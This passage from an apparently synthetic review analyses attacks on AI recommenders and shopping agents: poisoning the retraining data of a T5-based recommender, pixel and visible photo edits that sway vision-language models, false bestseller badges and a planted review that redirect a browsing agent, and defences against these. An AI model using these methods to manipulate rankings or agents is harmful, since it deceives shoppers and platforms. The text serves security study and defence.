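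The targets were the ten products with the fewest interactions. On Amazon's men's clothing, with VBPR as the recommender, the altered products reached the top 20 for 4.5% of users on average. An attack that uses the visual style of popular products reached 1.2%, Liu and Larson's insider attack 0.7% and their expert attack 0.2%. The advantage was much smaller under other conditions. On Tradesy, all four attacks reached between 1.0% and 1.4%. With DVBPR, a recommender that trains its own image network, none of them reached 1% on either dataset.

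Two results from Ling and colleagues suggest that real user preferences contribute less to the attack's gains than they claim. When they passed the photo through the image generator without the change based on users' tastes, it still reached 2.3% of users, about half the 4.5% reached with the full attack. When they attacked the Amazon recommender using histories from Tradesy users, the photo reached 4.3%, almost as much as with histories from Amazon's own users. The tables also omit the rate for unaltered photos, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5% the attack added.

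### Poisoning the next round of training

All the attacks described so far leave the recommender unchanged. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead tampers with the data used to retrain it. Its main target is VIP5, a recommender built on the language model T5. VIP5 reads a user's history as a sequence of product texts and images. The attacker controls 0.1% of user accounts and can choose their interactions and post reviews with images. The attacker knows which public models the recommender builds on, but not its trained weights.

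The attack has five steps:

1. **Choose a destination.** The attacker collects best-sellers from the target's category, such as popular jackets if the target is an obscure jacket. A public model turns the text and image of each best-seller $j$ into a joint embedding $z_j$. The destination is their centroid, rescaled to length 1:

$$z^{*}=\frac{\sum_j z_j}{\big\|\sum_j z_j\big\|}$$

2. **Find the words and image patches that matter most.** The public model's attention weights $A_{\ell p}$ show how strongly it links word $\ell$ to patch $p$. The attack averages each word's weights over all $L_v$ patches and each patch's weights over all $L_t$ words, and keeps the highest-scoring words and patches:

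$$s_\ell=\frac{1}{L_v}\sum_p A_{\ell p},\qquad s_p=\frac{1}{L_t}\sum_\ell A_{\ell p}$$

3. **Change both.** For the selected patches, the attack tries several small changes and keeps the one that brings the joint embedding closest to $z^{*}$. It then tries replacements for the selected words, rejecting any that read badly or no longer fit the image.
4. **Repeat.** Each change shifts the model's attention, so the attack recalculates the weights and chooses words and patches again.
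5. **Wait for retraining.** The attacker puts the edited product into the histories of the controlled accounts. When the platform next trains on its data, the recommender should learn to treat the product more like a best-seller.

Guan and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of Amazon reviews (clothing, sports and toys) and on MicroLens, which has 19,738 short videos and 100,000 users. The 0.1% limit allowed 19 to 39 accounts on the Amazon data and 100 on MicroLens. The targets came from the 20% of items with the fewest interactions. They compared the attack with ten older ones that change only interactions, text or images, or that target vision-language models in general. The table gives the exposure rate ER@20, in per cent, on the Amazon data for prompts that include examples.

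| Dataset | VENOMREC, small T5 | Best alternative, small T5 | VENOMREC, larger T5 | Best alternative, larger T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 71.7 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 28.6 |
| Sports | 58.4 | 16.5 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| Toys | 86.7 | 32.0 | 96.5 | 95.4 |

Across prompts with and without examples, VENOMREC's mean ER@20 was 0.73 on the small model, 0.52 above the best alternative. On the larger model, its average lead was only 0.12. The headline figures also leave out MicroLens, where VENOMREC reached 99% without examples in the prompt.

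The attack did little damage to other recommendations. On the clothing data, the share of users whose next product appeared in the top 20 fell only from 34.2% to 33.8%, so a platform that monitored average accuracy would probably miss the attack. But the recommender probably ranked a much shorter list of candidates than the full 23,033 products, since a 34% success rate would be remarkable for a choice among that many. A shorter list would also make high exposure rates easier to reach, so the exposure rates here are not comparable with the 4.5% for AUV-Fusion.

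The results also depend on how many accounts the attacker uses and how many products it promotes. When the attacker's share of accounts rose from 0.1% to 0.7%, the share of clothing users with the target in their top five rose from 12% to 85%. Promoting three products at once cut ER@20 on the clothing data from 72% to 29%, and promoting five cut it to 13%.

### Does agreement between image and text protect a recommender?

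Guan and colleagues argue that recommenders that combine images and text resist attacks on only one of the two, because whichever is left unchanged can correct the other. They claim that the same mechanism amplifies an attack that changes both in a coordinated way. They tested this on the clothing data by adding the parts of the attack one at a time.

| Parts of the attack | ER@5 | ER@20 |
|---|---|---|
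| False histories only | 1.4 | 26.7 |
| With image changes | 3.5 | 41.7 |
| With image and text changes, made separately | 7.2 | 56.2 |
| With image and text changes, coordinated | 11.6 | 71.7 |

Coordination added 15.5 points to ER@20. But changing only the images added 15 points, which should not have happened if the text corrected misleading images. Separate text changes then added another 14 points. These results look more like the sum of several useful changes than a defence that fails only against coordinated attacks. The coordinated version also recalculates its choices after every round, so it may simply search better. In Du and colleagues' joint attack on a reranker, the combined effect was also close to the sum of the separate effects.

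Part of VENOMREC's lead comes from its false histories, which place the target alongside best-sellers. Used alone, they achieved twice the exposure of the best older attack (26.7% against 13.3%). On the larger model, inserting the target at random positions in users' histories, without changing its text or image, achieved 95.4% exposure for toys. That result contradicts the idea that content-based recommenders resist false interactions.

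Another measurement casts doubt on the proposed mechanism. Guan and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the shifts in the image and text embeddings, which would be 1 if both moved in the same direction. It was 0.046 for clothing, 0.084 for sports and 0.0003 for toys, so the two shifts were almost unrelated, even for toys, where the attack worked best. Both shifts could still have brought the product closer to the best-sellers, but they hardly amount to a single signal that the model amplifies.

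### From image features to an uploaded photo

VENOMREC's experiments started from precomputed CLIP embeddings, and the attack changed image features derived from them rather than pixels. The limit on the size of the changes applies to those features, so it can't be used to judge how an altered photo would look. The published procedure has no step that turns the altered features back into an image.

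A real seller can upload only a picture, not its features. Since CLIP is public, the seller could try to compute a photo with the desired features, but there may be no natural-looking photo that produces them. The false histories and edited reviews are more realistic because they require only a few dozen accounts. The experiments did not test these two together without the image changes, but the exposure from combining them would exceed the 26.7% for false histories alone if the text edits help.

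An attack on an image can lose its effect when the platform processes the file. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MicroLens by trying to promote new, unwatched videos to people interested in something else, for example a cooking video to fans of games. A pixel attack with full knowledge of the model put the videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of the targeted users. This fell to 0.6% after simulated platform compression, resizing and cropping. An attack designed to withstand those steps might keep more of its effect. In the search experiments by Ju and colleagues, most altered images still worked after JPEG compression, though that was a milder test.

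Visible edits survived the same processing much better. Edits found by an automatic search over captions, stickers, colours, crops and hashtags still raised the videos by an average of 32 percentage points of the ranking. The share of targeted users who had the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. Captions and hashtags made from random words produced 25.7 of the 32 points, so most of the gain came from the model generally ranking videos with certain visible edits higher, not from matching the audience's interests.

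The search favoured the attacker because it allowed up to 200 edits per target to be checked against the model's exact rankings. However, edits chosen using a different model still gained 24 points. When the recommender also used click-based vectors for established videos, the gain fell from 32 to 19 points, probably because the vectors gave those videos an advantage that a new video could not match by changing its cover. Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether the edited covers looked natural or made them want to watch.

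## Experiments with realistic photo edits, added text and AI-generated images

Without computing pixel noise, a seller can make a photo do better with a model by asking an image generator for a more attractive version, pasting on a badge or replacing the photo with a generated one. Shoppers can see these changes and may consider them legitimate, so it is harder to say when a model's response to them is an error.

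### One photo edited three ways

A seller could change a plain photo of a grey running shoe on a white background to present the shoe better, lie about it or attack the model.

| Edit | What a shopper sees | What the shopper now believes about the shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Better presentation: place the shoe on a gravel path in morning light | A nicer picture | Nothing false, if the shoe suits gravel |
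| Deception: add a "Bestseller" badge to a shoe that hardly sells | A claim of popularity | Something false |
| Adversarial perturbation: change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255 | The original photo, perhaps with faint grain | Nothing new |

Deception can fool both people and models, while an adversarial perturbation affects only the model. Whether an edit is presentation or deception depends on facts about the shoe that the photo may not show. A gravel path in the photo is misleading if the shoe has a smooth sole meant for roads, and a best-seller badge is honest if the shoe does sell best. A model given only the photo can't tell a true badge from a false one, but a shop can check the badge against its own sales figures.

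Some edits fall between these categories. A seller could try hundreds of backgrounds for a product photo and keep the one that a particular VLM scores highest. The picture would contain nothing false, but the seller would have chosen it the way an attacker chooses noise, by searching for whatever raises the model's score.

### Nine models choosing between two photos

In *Visual Persuasion* (ICML 2026), Cherep, Maes and colleagues tested visible image edits on four tasks, in which an AI agent had to recommend a product, a house, a hotel or a job candidate. Each task had 100 starting images. The products came from 20 Amazon categories, the houses had similar prices, and the candidates were computer-generated people.

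Google's image model Nano Banana first edited each picture once, following a short instruction. For products, the instruction was to make the item more appealing to shoppers without changing the item itself. The team then used three methods to improve the edits further. Their own method, CVPO, works as a contest:

1. The image model makes two edited versions of a picture.
2. Three judges, all using the VLM Gemini 3 Flash with different prompts, compare the versions in both orders. A vote counts only if the judge picks the same version both times.
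3. The judges explain what would have made them choose the losing version, and a model turns this feedback into new editing instructions.
4. The best of the resulting pictures replaces the loser.
5. The contest continues until the votes are about even or it reaches 30 rounds. The average was 17.

The other two methods are VFD, which tests one new edit at a time against the current best picture, and VTG, which revises the instructions in response to written criticism without comparing pictures with each other.

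For the final test, nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received pictures of two different items and a one-line request to recommend one. The team repeated each comparison with the order reversed and discarded inconsistent choices. They also recruited 154 people for three online experiments, and 64 of them made the same kind of comparison. The table shows each version's win rate in per cent, averaged over the four tasks and, for the VLMs, over the nine models.

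| Method | VLMs, original | VLMs, one edit | VLMs, optimised | People, original | People, one edit | People, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPO | 28 | 55 | 70 | 29 | 59 | 66 |
| VFD | 28 | 53 | 73 | 30 | 56 | 68 |
| VTG | 30 | 57 | 67 | 30 | 62 | 62 |

A single edit raised the VLMs' probability of choosing an item by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the task and method. Optimisation with CVPO or VFD often added another 0.1 to 0.3, while VTG sometimes added almost nothing.

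These figures are averages over different opponents, so they don't directly measure the advantage one seller gains by editing a photo when the others don't. Assuming every pair contained two different versions, a standard model of paired choices implies that a photo edited once would beat an unedited rival about 68% of the time, and a photo optimised with CVPO would do so about 76% of the time.

A real agent would probably be somewhat less sensitive, because it sees the items in only one order and can't discard its inconsistent choices. For example, if 30% of choices depended only on position, the 76% would fall to 68%.

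### What the edits changed

The product edits mostly added furnished rooms, gardens, warm light, props or people using the item, but some VFD edits added promotional text or logos, or changed the product's material. Edits to house photos added pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens and removed power lines. Edits to hotel photos added marble tables and city views. An agent that prefers a house with a pool is behaving sensibly, but the edited photo shows a pool that the house doesn't have.

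Cherep and colleagues checked whether people could match each original to its optimised version. Both raters failed on only 11 of 400 pairs, 10 of them pictures of job candidates. The main subject therefore usually stayed recognisable, but a picture of a house edited to add a pool it doesn't have could pass the same check. The team acknowledges that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy. Their results therefore mix honest presentation with deception, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

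They also turned the most common CVPO changes into general editing advice. For products, this advice did worse than asking for a more appealing picture. Separate advice for each product category did slightly better on new products, winning 59% of comparisons while the simple request won 56%, but the difference could be due to chance. A seller could get most of the benefit from one short request.

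### Is a shared preference a failure?

People preferred the edited pictures about as strongly as the VLMs did. Their preference was weaker for products than for the other tasks, but still close to the VLMs'. Averaged over the three methods, one edit raised a product picture's win rate among people from 38% to 56%. In the separate test on new products, it raised the win rate among VLMs from 36% to 56%.

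Whether an agent should be influenced by photo edits depends on its purpose. If it is meant to choose what its user would have chosen, then it should respond to the edits that would sway the user. If it is meant to find the better blender, a sunny kitchen in the background shouldn't affect its choice. *Visual Persuasion* doesn't measure which product was better, so it can't show that the edits led to worse purchases. When two backpacks are equally good, switching between them doesn't harm the shopper, although one seller loses a sale.

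VLMs may prefer attractive images partly because those images are clearer. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared pairs of images generated from the same prompt. The images people preferred also matched their captions more closely in the models' embeddings. However, in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, Park and Kim (2025) found that VLMs only partly reproduce human judgements of whether an image supports a message. The models often treated persuasive cues as sufficient evidence when people did not.

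In *Visual Persuasion*, models and people differed most clearly when comparing the three methods' optimised pictures with one another. Qwen3-VL-235B chose CVPO's pictures in 77% of their comparisons and VTG's in 13%. GPT-5.2 chose them in 67% and 21%. The 50 people who made these comparisons chose CVPO's pictures 52% of the time and VTG's 51%. The experiment with people was too small to detect subtle preferences, but it would have detected a gap as large as the models'. People and models evidently agree about the first, obvious improvements, while some of the later optimisation appeals mainly to models.

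A platform could decide which edits to worry about by comparing their effects on models and on people. If an edit greatly raises a model's preference for a product but has little effect on people's preference, it works much like an adversarial perturbation, even if everything in the picture is true.

### Why edits won pairs but barely moved a list

These effects seem to conflict with the result of Du and colleagues, whose ordinary seller gained only 0.30 places in a list of ten by using commercial models to rewrite the text and edit the photo. Part of the conflict comes from the units. If a product beats each of its nine rivals with probability $p$, its expected rank is

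$$1+9(1-p)$$

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.68, the estimate for a single edit, should therefore improve the rank by 1.6 places. A gain of 0.30 places corresponds to winning only 53% of pairs. The effect in *Visual Persuasion* is still about five times as large on the same scale.

Under the same model of choice, a product that wins 68% of its pairwise comparisons after an edit would come first in a list of ten otherwise equal products about 19% of the time, up from 10% before the edit. An edit can therefore appear to have a large effect in pairwise comparisons and still usually fail to put a product at the top of the list.

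The amount of other information the models received probably explains much of the remaining gap. The models in *Visual Persuasion* were given only two pictures and a one-line request, so the pictures were their only basis for choosing. Du and colleagues' ranker also received names, brands, prices and descriptions. Photos still affected its rankings, since computed changes to the photo alone raised a product by 1.30 places.

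The two experiments also used different image editors, and Du and colleagues tested only one small, older VLM. Lack of feedback can't explain the gap, because the single edits in *Visual Persuasion* used no feedback either. To find the cause, researchers would need to test the same edited photos in pairs and in lists, with and without descriptions. Until then, the results from pairs are a better guide to how an agent chooses between two shortlisted options by their photos than to how a ranker orders ten full listings.

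### A false bestseller badge

In June 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (*Who Pays the Price?*) tested how a shopping agent responds to false claims in a product photo. They asked the agent, the browser tool BrowserUse running GPT-5, to find the best Diet Pepsi option in a mock shop that offered packs of 8, 12 and 15. They added false bestseller badges and other misleading signs of quality to the photo of the 15-pack, which the agent had chosen least often, and left the text of the listings unchanged. The table shows the agent's choices as percentages of 30 runs per condition.

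| Pack | Original photo | False badges | False badges, with ratings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70 | 20 | 63 |
| 8 | 20 | 3 | 13 |
| 15 (target) | 10 | 77 | 23 |

The agent chose the target in 3 runs without the badges and 23 with them, a change far too large to be chance. When the page also showed a low rating for the target, the agent chose it in 7 runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the low rating weakens the effect of the badges without removing it. The drop from 23 runs to 7 is clear, but the difference between 3 and 7 could easily be chance. They also report no test with ratings and the original photo, which would be the proper comparison.

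A star rating that contradicts a malicious review may protect some models much more than others. In a related test, the team planted a malicious review meant to make the agent cancel an order. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 56% of runs when the review's star rating matched its text and in 19% when the two disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86% of runs either way.

The three packs held the same drink, so the agent had little besides the badges on which to base its choice. A false badge might have less influence on a choice between laptops with different specifications. Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as an existence proof, which is reasonable because it covered only one product, one altered photo and one agent. The attack is still worrying because it requires no knowledge of the model and almost no skill.

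### Words painted into pictures

A typographic attack puts misleading words into an image. If a seller adds "waterproof" across the background of a photo of an ordinary shoe, a retriever that reads text in images might rank the photo highly for "waterproof running shoes". The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. Text probably helped the generated images in Shereen and colleagues' search experiments, but writing on the photo barely affected Kimi-VL in Seip and Hein's tests on shopping agents.

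Recent work on typographic attacks mostly concerns recognition. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) considers an attacker who wants a VLM to misidentify several images. A gatekeeper would easily notice the same words on every image, so the attacker has to vary them, which makes the similarity between the words and each picture important. This suggests that a seller might do better with a plausible false claim, such as "leather" on a synthetic shoe, than with an unrelated one, but the experiments did not measure search rankings.

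VLM-based retrievers could be more vulnerable to text added to images than CLIP-style ones. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) found that the embeddings of multimodal language models mainly represent textual meaning, while those of CLIP and SigLIP2 balance text and images more evenly. However, a model can represent meaning in a language-like way without giving extra weight to words printed in a photo. A direct test would add true, false and irrelevant words to the same product photos and measure how their rank changes for matching queries.

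Adding text to an image doesn't always raise a VLM's scores. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested five automatic judges of image edits, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Overlaid text lowered their scores for preserving detail by 0.21 to 0.92 points on a ten-point scale, and stickers lowered them by 0.45 to 1.71. A "bandwagon" cue, or sign of popularity, raised the same scores by 0.21 to 0.69. The judges had a different task from a shopping agent, but the results suggest that a badge's claim matters more than the mere presence of text.

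### AI-generated images in search results

A seller might also replace a real photo with an AI-generated one. Xu, Deng and colleagues (*Invisible Relevance Bias*, 2023) reported that retrievers tend to rank AI-generated images above real ones with the same meaning. To test this fairly, they needed to pair each photo with a generated image that matched the search queries no better than the photo did.

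The researchers started with Flickr30K and MSCOCO, two collections in which each photo has five captions. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one fuller description, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced several pictures from it. They kept the picture whose CLIP embedding was closest to that of the real photo. This process raised the average similarity between real photos and their generated counterparts to 0.65, from 0.53 for pictures made from a single caption.

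Five people then judged which image fitted each caption better. On Flickr30K, they chose the real photo 46% of the time and the generated one 14%, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. The results for MSCOCO were almost the same. If anything, the real photos should therefore have ranked higher.

The team next put the real and generated images into one collection and searched it with the captions. The table shows the percentage of Flickr30K searches in which the matching real or generated image came first. The last column gives the generated images' share of those first places.

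| Retriever | Real image first | Generated image first | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 87 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 56 |
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 55 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 54 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 53 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 50 |

FLAVA very strongly favored generated images, while BEIT-3 showed no preference for them in first place. For the other four models, the generated image won 53 to 56% of the time. On MSCOCO, FLAVA's share fell to 68%, and the other models' shares ranged from 50 to 53%. The effect was widespread but usually small, and much smaller than the effect of a visible edit in *Visual Persuasion*.

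The generator worked from the same captions that later served as queries, which is a weakness of the test. A generated picture may show exactly what the captions mention and little else, whereas a real photo contains clutter. The human check is evidence against this explanation, as is the finding that most of the retrievers tested did no better when searching only generated images than when searching only real photos. FLAVA was the exception on Flickr30K, where it did somewhat better with generated images.

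### A hidden signal or a cleaner picture?

Xu and colleagues suggest that generated images contain something like a watermark that image encoders detect but people don't. To look for it, they retrained VSE to stop favouring generated images, then measured how each image's embedding had changed. The changes were similar for pictures of very different subjects. When they added the reverse of these changes to the embeddings of real photos in the original model, the real photos gained the advantage.

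This shows that a common shift in the embeddings is enough to produce the preference, but not that generated images contain a hidden signal. As with hubs, moving any set of embeddings towards the average query raises their scores for many searches. The retraining lowered the generated images' scores, so its reverse would raise the scores of real photos.

The cause could also be visible to people. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found that CLIP's scores for qualities such as beauty, noisiness and sharpness differ noticeably between real and generated images. A retriever may give higher scores to sharp, clean pictures. If so, retouching a real photo could bring much of the same benefit, and a rule against generated images would not address the cause.

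VSE's preference for generated images grew stronger when Xu and colleagues replaced more of its training photos with generated ones. This could create a feedback loop in which generated images rank higher, enter more training sets and then rank higher still. *Generative Ghost* (2025) found a similar preference for AI-generated videos, and this preference also grew with their share of the training data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines how fine-tuning affects the corresponding preference in text search.

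The results on video and text make it plausible that newer image retrievers also prefer AI-generated images, but they don't establish it. The image tests used pictures from a 2023 generator and retrievers that predate the current VLM embedding models. BEIT-3 ranked real and generated images first equally often, so not every retriever has this preference. *Visual Persuasion* doesn't settle the question either, because Nano Banana had processed even its "original" pictures to give them the same shape and resolution. A general preference for generated images therefore can't easily explain why the models favoured the edited ones.

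## Experiments with defences

A platform can defend a ranking when it trains the model, when a seller uploads a photo, when it scores the items in its index, and when a model makes the final choice. Good tests of a defence include an attacker who knows about it, because they can account for it when computing changes to a photo.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training shows the model altered inputs while it learns. It is a minimax problem:

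$$\min_{\Theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L(\Theta,\,x+\delta)$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the change $\delta$, within the budget $\varepsilon$, that raises the training loss $L$ the most. It usually consists of one or more gradient steps. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's parameters $\Theta$ to lower the loss on the altered input.

Image rankers often learn from a query $q$, a matching item $p$ and a non-matching item $n$, with the loss

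$$\big[\beta+d(q,p)-d(q,n)\big]_+$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings. The loss is zero once the matching item is closer than the other by a margin $\beta$. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues reported that adversarial training applied directly to a ranker made the model collapse, because the altered examples were too hard to learn from. A collapsed model gives all images nearly the same embedding.

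A model can reduce its loss by collapsing. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and the attacker pushes the matching item out to a distance of 1.0 and pulls the non-matching item in to 0.3. The loss is then 0.9. If the model instead maps every image to the same point, both distances are zero and the loss is only 0.2 whatever the attacker does, but the ranking is meaningless.

Zhou and colleagues first avoided collapse by training on images whose embeddings the attack had moved as far as possible in any direction. The model learned slowly because many of these moves were irrelevant to ranking. Their better method, the anti-collapse triplet (ACT), moves the matching and non-matching items towards each other and trains the model to separate them. At worst, the two embeddings coincide and the loss is $\beta$. A collapsed model would have the same loss, so collapsing would not reduce it.

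The table shows Recall@1 (%) on unaltered images and a robustness score, which is the average of ten measurements of resistance to attack. The best possible robustness score is 100.

| Images | Recall@1, ordinary | Recall@1, ACT | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0 | 98.6 | 13.3 | 78.6 |
| Small pictures of clothes | 87.6 | 79.4 | 4.5 | 67.7 |
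| Birds | 53.9 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 33.9 |
| Cars | 62.5 | 43.4 | 3.6 | 38.6 |
| eBay products | 62.9 | 47.5 | 4.0 | 50.8 |

An attack with a budget of 8/255 on the ordinary eBay model moved a random product from the middle of the list to the top 0.1%. With ACT, the product reached only the top 24.1%, or about 14,500th place out of 60,000. The test was fair because the attacker had full access to the defended model.

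Adversarial training lost a quarter of the correct first results on eBay photos and half of those on bird photos. It also made training much slower. The test attacks took 32 steps, and if the training attacks took as many steps, each batch needed over 30 times the usual computation. All the photo experiments used one small network, ResNet-18, so they are weak evidence about how much accuracy a current VLM would lose.

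### Every product as a possible target

A platform trains its recommender before a seller decides which product to promote, so it can't practise against that particular promotion. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, deal with this by treating every item as a possible target. Their method, UAT-MC, starts from a trained recommender and takes a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. It alters the image and text embeddings of both items to raise the loss

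$$L'=-\ln\sigma(h'_u\cdot h'_+-h'_u\cdot h'_-)$$

where $h'_u$, $h'_+$ and $h'_-$ are the resulting vectors for the user, the chosen item and the other item, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss is high when the unchosen item outscores the chosen one. Any item can be the unchosen one for some user, so the model learns to resist promotions across the catalogue.

The method also coordinates the changes to images and text. To promote a product to many users, an attacker adds up their gradients, but the users who dominate the image gradient may not be those who dominate the text gradient. Xian and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of users in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It averaged between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the model and dataset. For groups of equal size, these figures mean that 42 to 73% of the members are the same, although Xian and colleagues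 call the groups largely distinct.

To make the two changes work together, UAT-MC adds an alignment term:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\cos(\Gamma_{v+},\Gamma_{t+})+\cos(\Gamma_{v-},\Gamma_{t-})$$

Each $\Gamma$ is the gradient of $L'$ with respect to the image embedding ($v$) or text embedding ($t$) of the chosen ($+$) or unchosen ($-$) item. The attacking step raises $L'+\alpha L_{\text{align}}$ and may change each embedding by up to 10% of its length. The defending step then lowers $L+\lambda L'$, where $L$ is the ordinary loss on unaltered items, plus a penalty on large parameters. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of alignment, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of robustness.

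Xian and colleagues attacked 100 products that had only five interactions each, one product at a time. They tested VBPR and MMGCN, a recommender that builds a separate graph of users and items for each type of content. The table shows the average percentage of users who had the target in their top 50. The results are for their strongest attack, which takes ten gradient steps and includes the alignment term.

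| Data and model | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, trained without alignment | Attack, UAT-MC | Change in ordinary Recall@10 with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667 | 4.143 | 2.451 | 1.544 | −5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622 | 3.421 | 0.516 | 0.520 | −17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025 | 7.279 | 0.029 | 0.026 | −13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024 | 0.581 | 0.044 | 0.041 | −18% |
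| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036 | 1.438 | 0.312 | 0.038 | −13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014 | 9.134 | 0.036 | 0.032 | −8% |

On the clothing data with MMGCN, the attack raised a product's audience from about 6 users to about 3,600. With the UAT-MC defence, the audience under attack reached about 13 users.

Adversarial training without alignment achieved most of this. Alignment made a large difference only for VBPR on the baby and clothing data. Xian and colleagues argue that aligned attacks are stronger and so provide better training, but this is doubtful because alignment raised the exposure from this attack on undefended models by only 0.4 to 1.6%. Alignment may help in some other way, or the difference may be partly due to tuning.

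Ordinary recommendation quality fell substantially, by 6 to 16% on NDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. Xian and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable, but JD.com's team treats a gain of 0.10% as valuable, so this defence would be worthwhile only for a shop that was losing a lot to manipulation. Training takes roughly twice as long with one attacking step per batch, and probably longer with alignment, which requires the gradient of a gradient. Serving recommendations takes no longer.

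The attacker knew the defended model but never exceeded the budget used in training. The defence depends heavily on that budget. When the team trained VBPR on the sports data against changes of 5%, an attack of 10% raised the targets' exposure about 25-fold. After training at 10%, the same attack raised it by only a tenth.

UAT-MC's experiments altered embeddings rather than pixels, and altering a real photo could easily move its embedding by more than 10%. In the experiments on adversarial hubs, faint pixel changes turned a photo's ImageBind embedding by almost 60 degrees, which moves it by nearly its whole length. Yin and colleagues also tested an older defence that trains on altered image features. Under a one-step pixel attack, it kept the right product in the top ten for 2.6% of users, compared with 2.9% for an undefended recommender. UAT-MC may do better, but only a test with altered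 photos and descriptions would show whether it protects against real sellers.

### Encoders that ignore small changes

A developer could instead make the image encoder robust, by penalising the largest shift that a small pixel change can cause in an embedding. This would help protect every ranker built on that encoder. Zhou and colleagues tried such a penalty on the small pictures of clothes. Recall@1 fell from 87.6% to 71.2%, a larger drop than with ACT, and the robustness score of 59.0 was also worse than ACT's.

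Zhang, Suya and colleagues expect adversarial training to work poorly for modern retrieval. They argue, without experiments, that it scales badly to large models and detailed photos, and that a retriever needs to be sensitive to small differences. Two shoes may differ only in their stitching, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes might give them the same embedding.

This conflict isn't inevitable, since faint noise across a whole photo is a different kind of change from new stitching. But a shop should test a robust encoder's Recall@1 on unaltered photos of near-identical products.

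### Cleaning and checking uploaded photos

A platform can process photos as they arrive instead of changing its ranker. Yin and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the clean version of an altered photo. Its loss compares the reconstruction with the clean photo, both pixel by pixel and by the features that a standard image network computes from each. The loss includes these features because faint noise grows as it passes through such a network.

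A second network, the detector, compares each uploaded photo with its reconstruction. The two should be nearly the same if the photo was clean, so the system flags the photo if their features differ by more than a threshold. The two networks train together, and removing the detector also made the reconstruction worse.

The team tested this with VBPR on Amazon's men's clothing, ranking one product that each user had chosen against 100 others. On clean photos, the chosen product ranked in the top ten for 42.6% of users, with or without reconstruction. A one-step attack cut this to 2.9%, and reconstruction restored it to 41.0%. A multi-step attack cut it to zero, and reconstruction raised it only to 8.9%, slightly below the 9.9% expected from a random order. Adding random resizing and padding to reconstruction raised it to 27.2%.

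Those attacks aimed to spoil the recommendations in general. The defence appeared to work better against attacks that promote particular products. With a budget of 8/255, Liu and Larson's insider attack raised the target products' average predicted score by 2.87 without the defence and by 0.08 with it. Yin and colleagues don't report how many places the 0.08 increase moved the products up the ranking.

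The detector classified 88 to 97% of photos correctly, depending on the data and the strength of the noise. About half of the test photos were altered, but a real shop would have far fewer. Suppose one photo in 1,000 is altered and the detector is right 95% of the time on both altered and unaltered photos. Among a million photos, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 altered ones but also flag about 50,000 unaltered ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false. A shop could use such a detector to choose photos for further checks, but not to justify removing listings.

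Yin and colleagues do not report testing against an attacker who knew about the reconstruction step. Such an attacker could compute the gradient through the reconstruction network as well and average it over random resizings, as other attacks already do with random crops. The extra computation should be manageable, since a shop needs to process each photo only once.

The paper also lists results for a second recommender, DVBPR, but on both datasets and under every attack they equal the VBPR results multiplied by about 1.112, within rounding. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the defence is best regarded as tested on one recommender.

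Simpler processing reduces accuracy more. Zhang, Suya and colleagues applied common transformations such as JPEG compression, blur, colour changes and flips, which lowered clean Recall@1 by 14.1% on average across the retrievers they tested. When the attacker included the same transformations in the optimisation, a planted photo still came first for 24.6% of searches with ImageBind, down from 85.1% without a defence.

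### Correcting the scores of hubs

A platform can also look for hubs in its index. Querybank normalisation uses a collection of typical queries to find the items that appear among their top results. When such an item comes first for a new query $q$, the method replaces its score with

$$\eta(q,x)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,s(q,x))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta\,s(b,x))}$$

where $s$ is the similarity, the sum runs over the sample queries $b$ closest to item $x$, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the correction. To see the effect, apply the formula to two photos with $\beta=20$. A genuine photo has a similarity of 0.35 to the user's query and 0.15 to each of its closest sample queries. A hub has 0.39 to all of them. The hub starts ahead, but after the correction the genuine photo's score is about 55 times as high.

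The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' results with ImageBind, as the percentage of target queries for which the planted photo reached each part of the search results.

| Planted photo | First place, uncorrected | First place, corrected | Top 10, uncorrected | Top 10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub for all queries | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Hub for captions sharing a word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
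| Hub for captions with similar meanings | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

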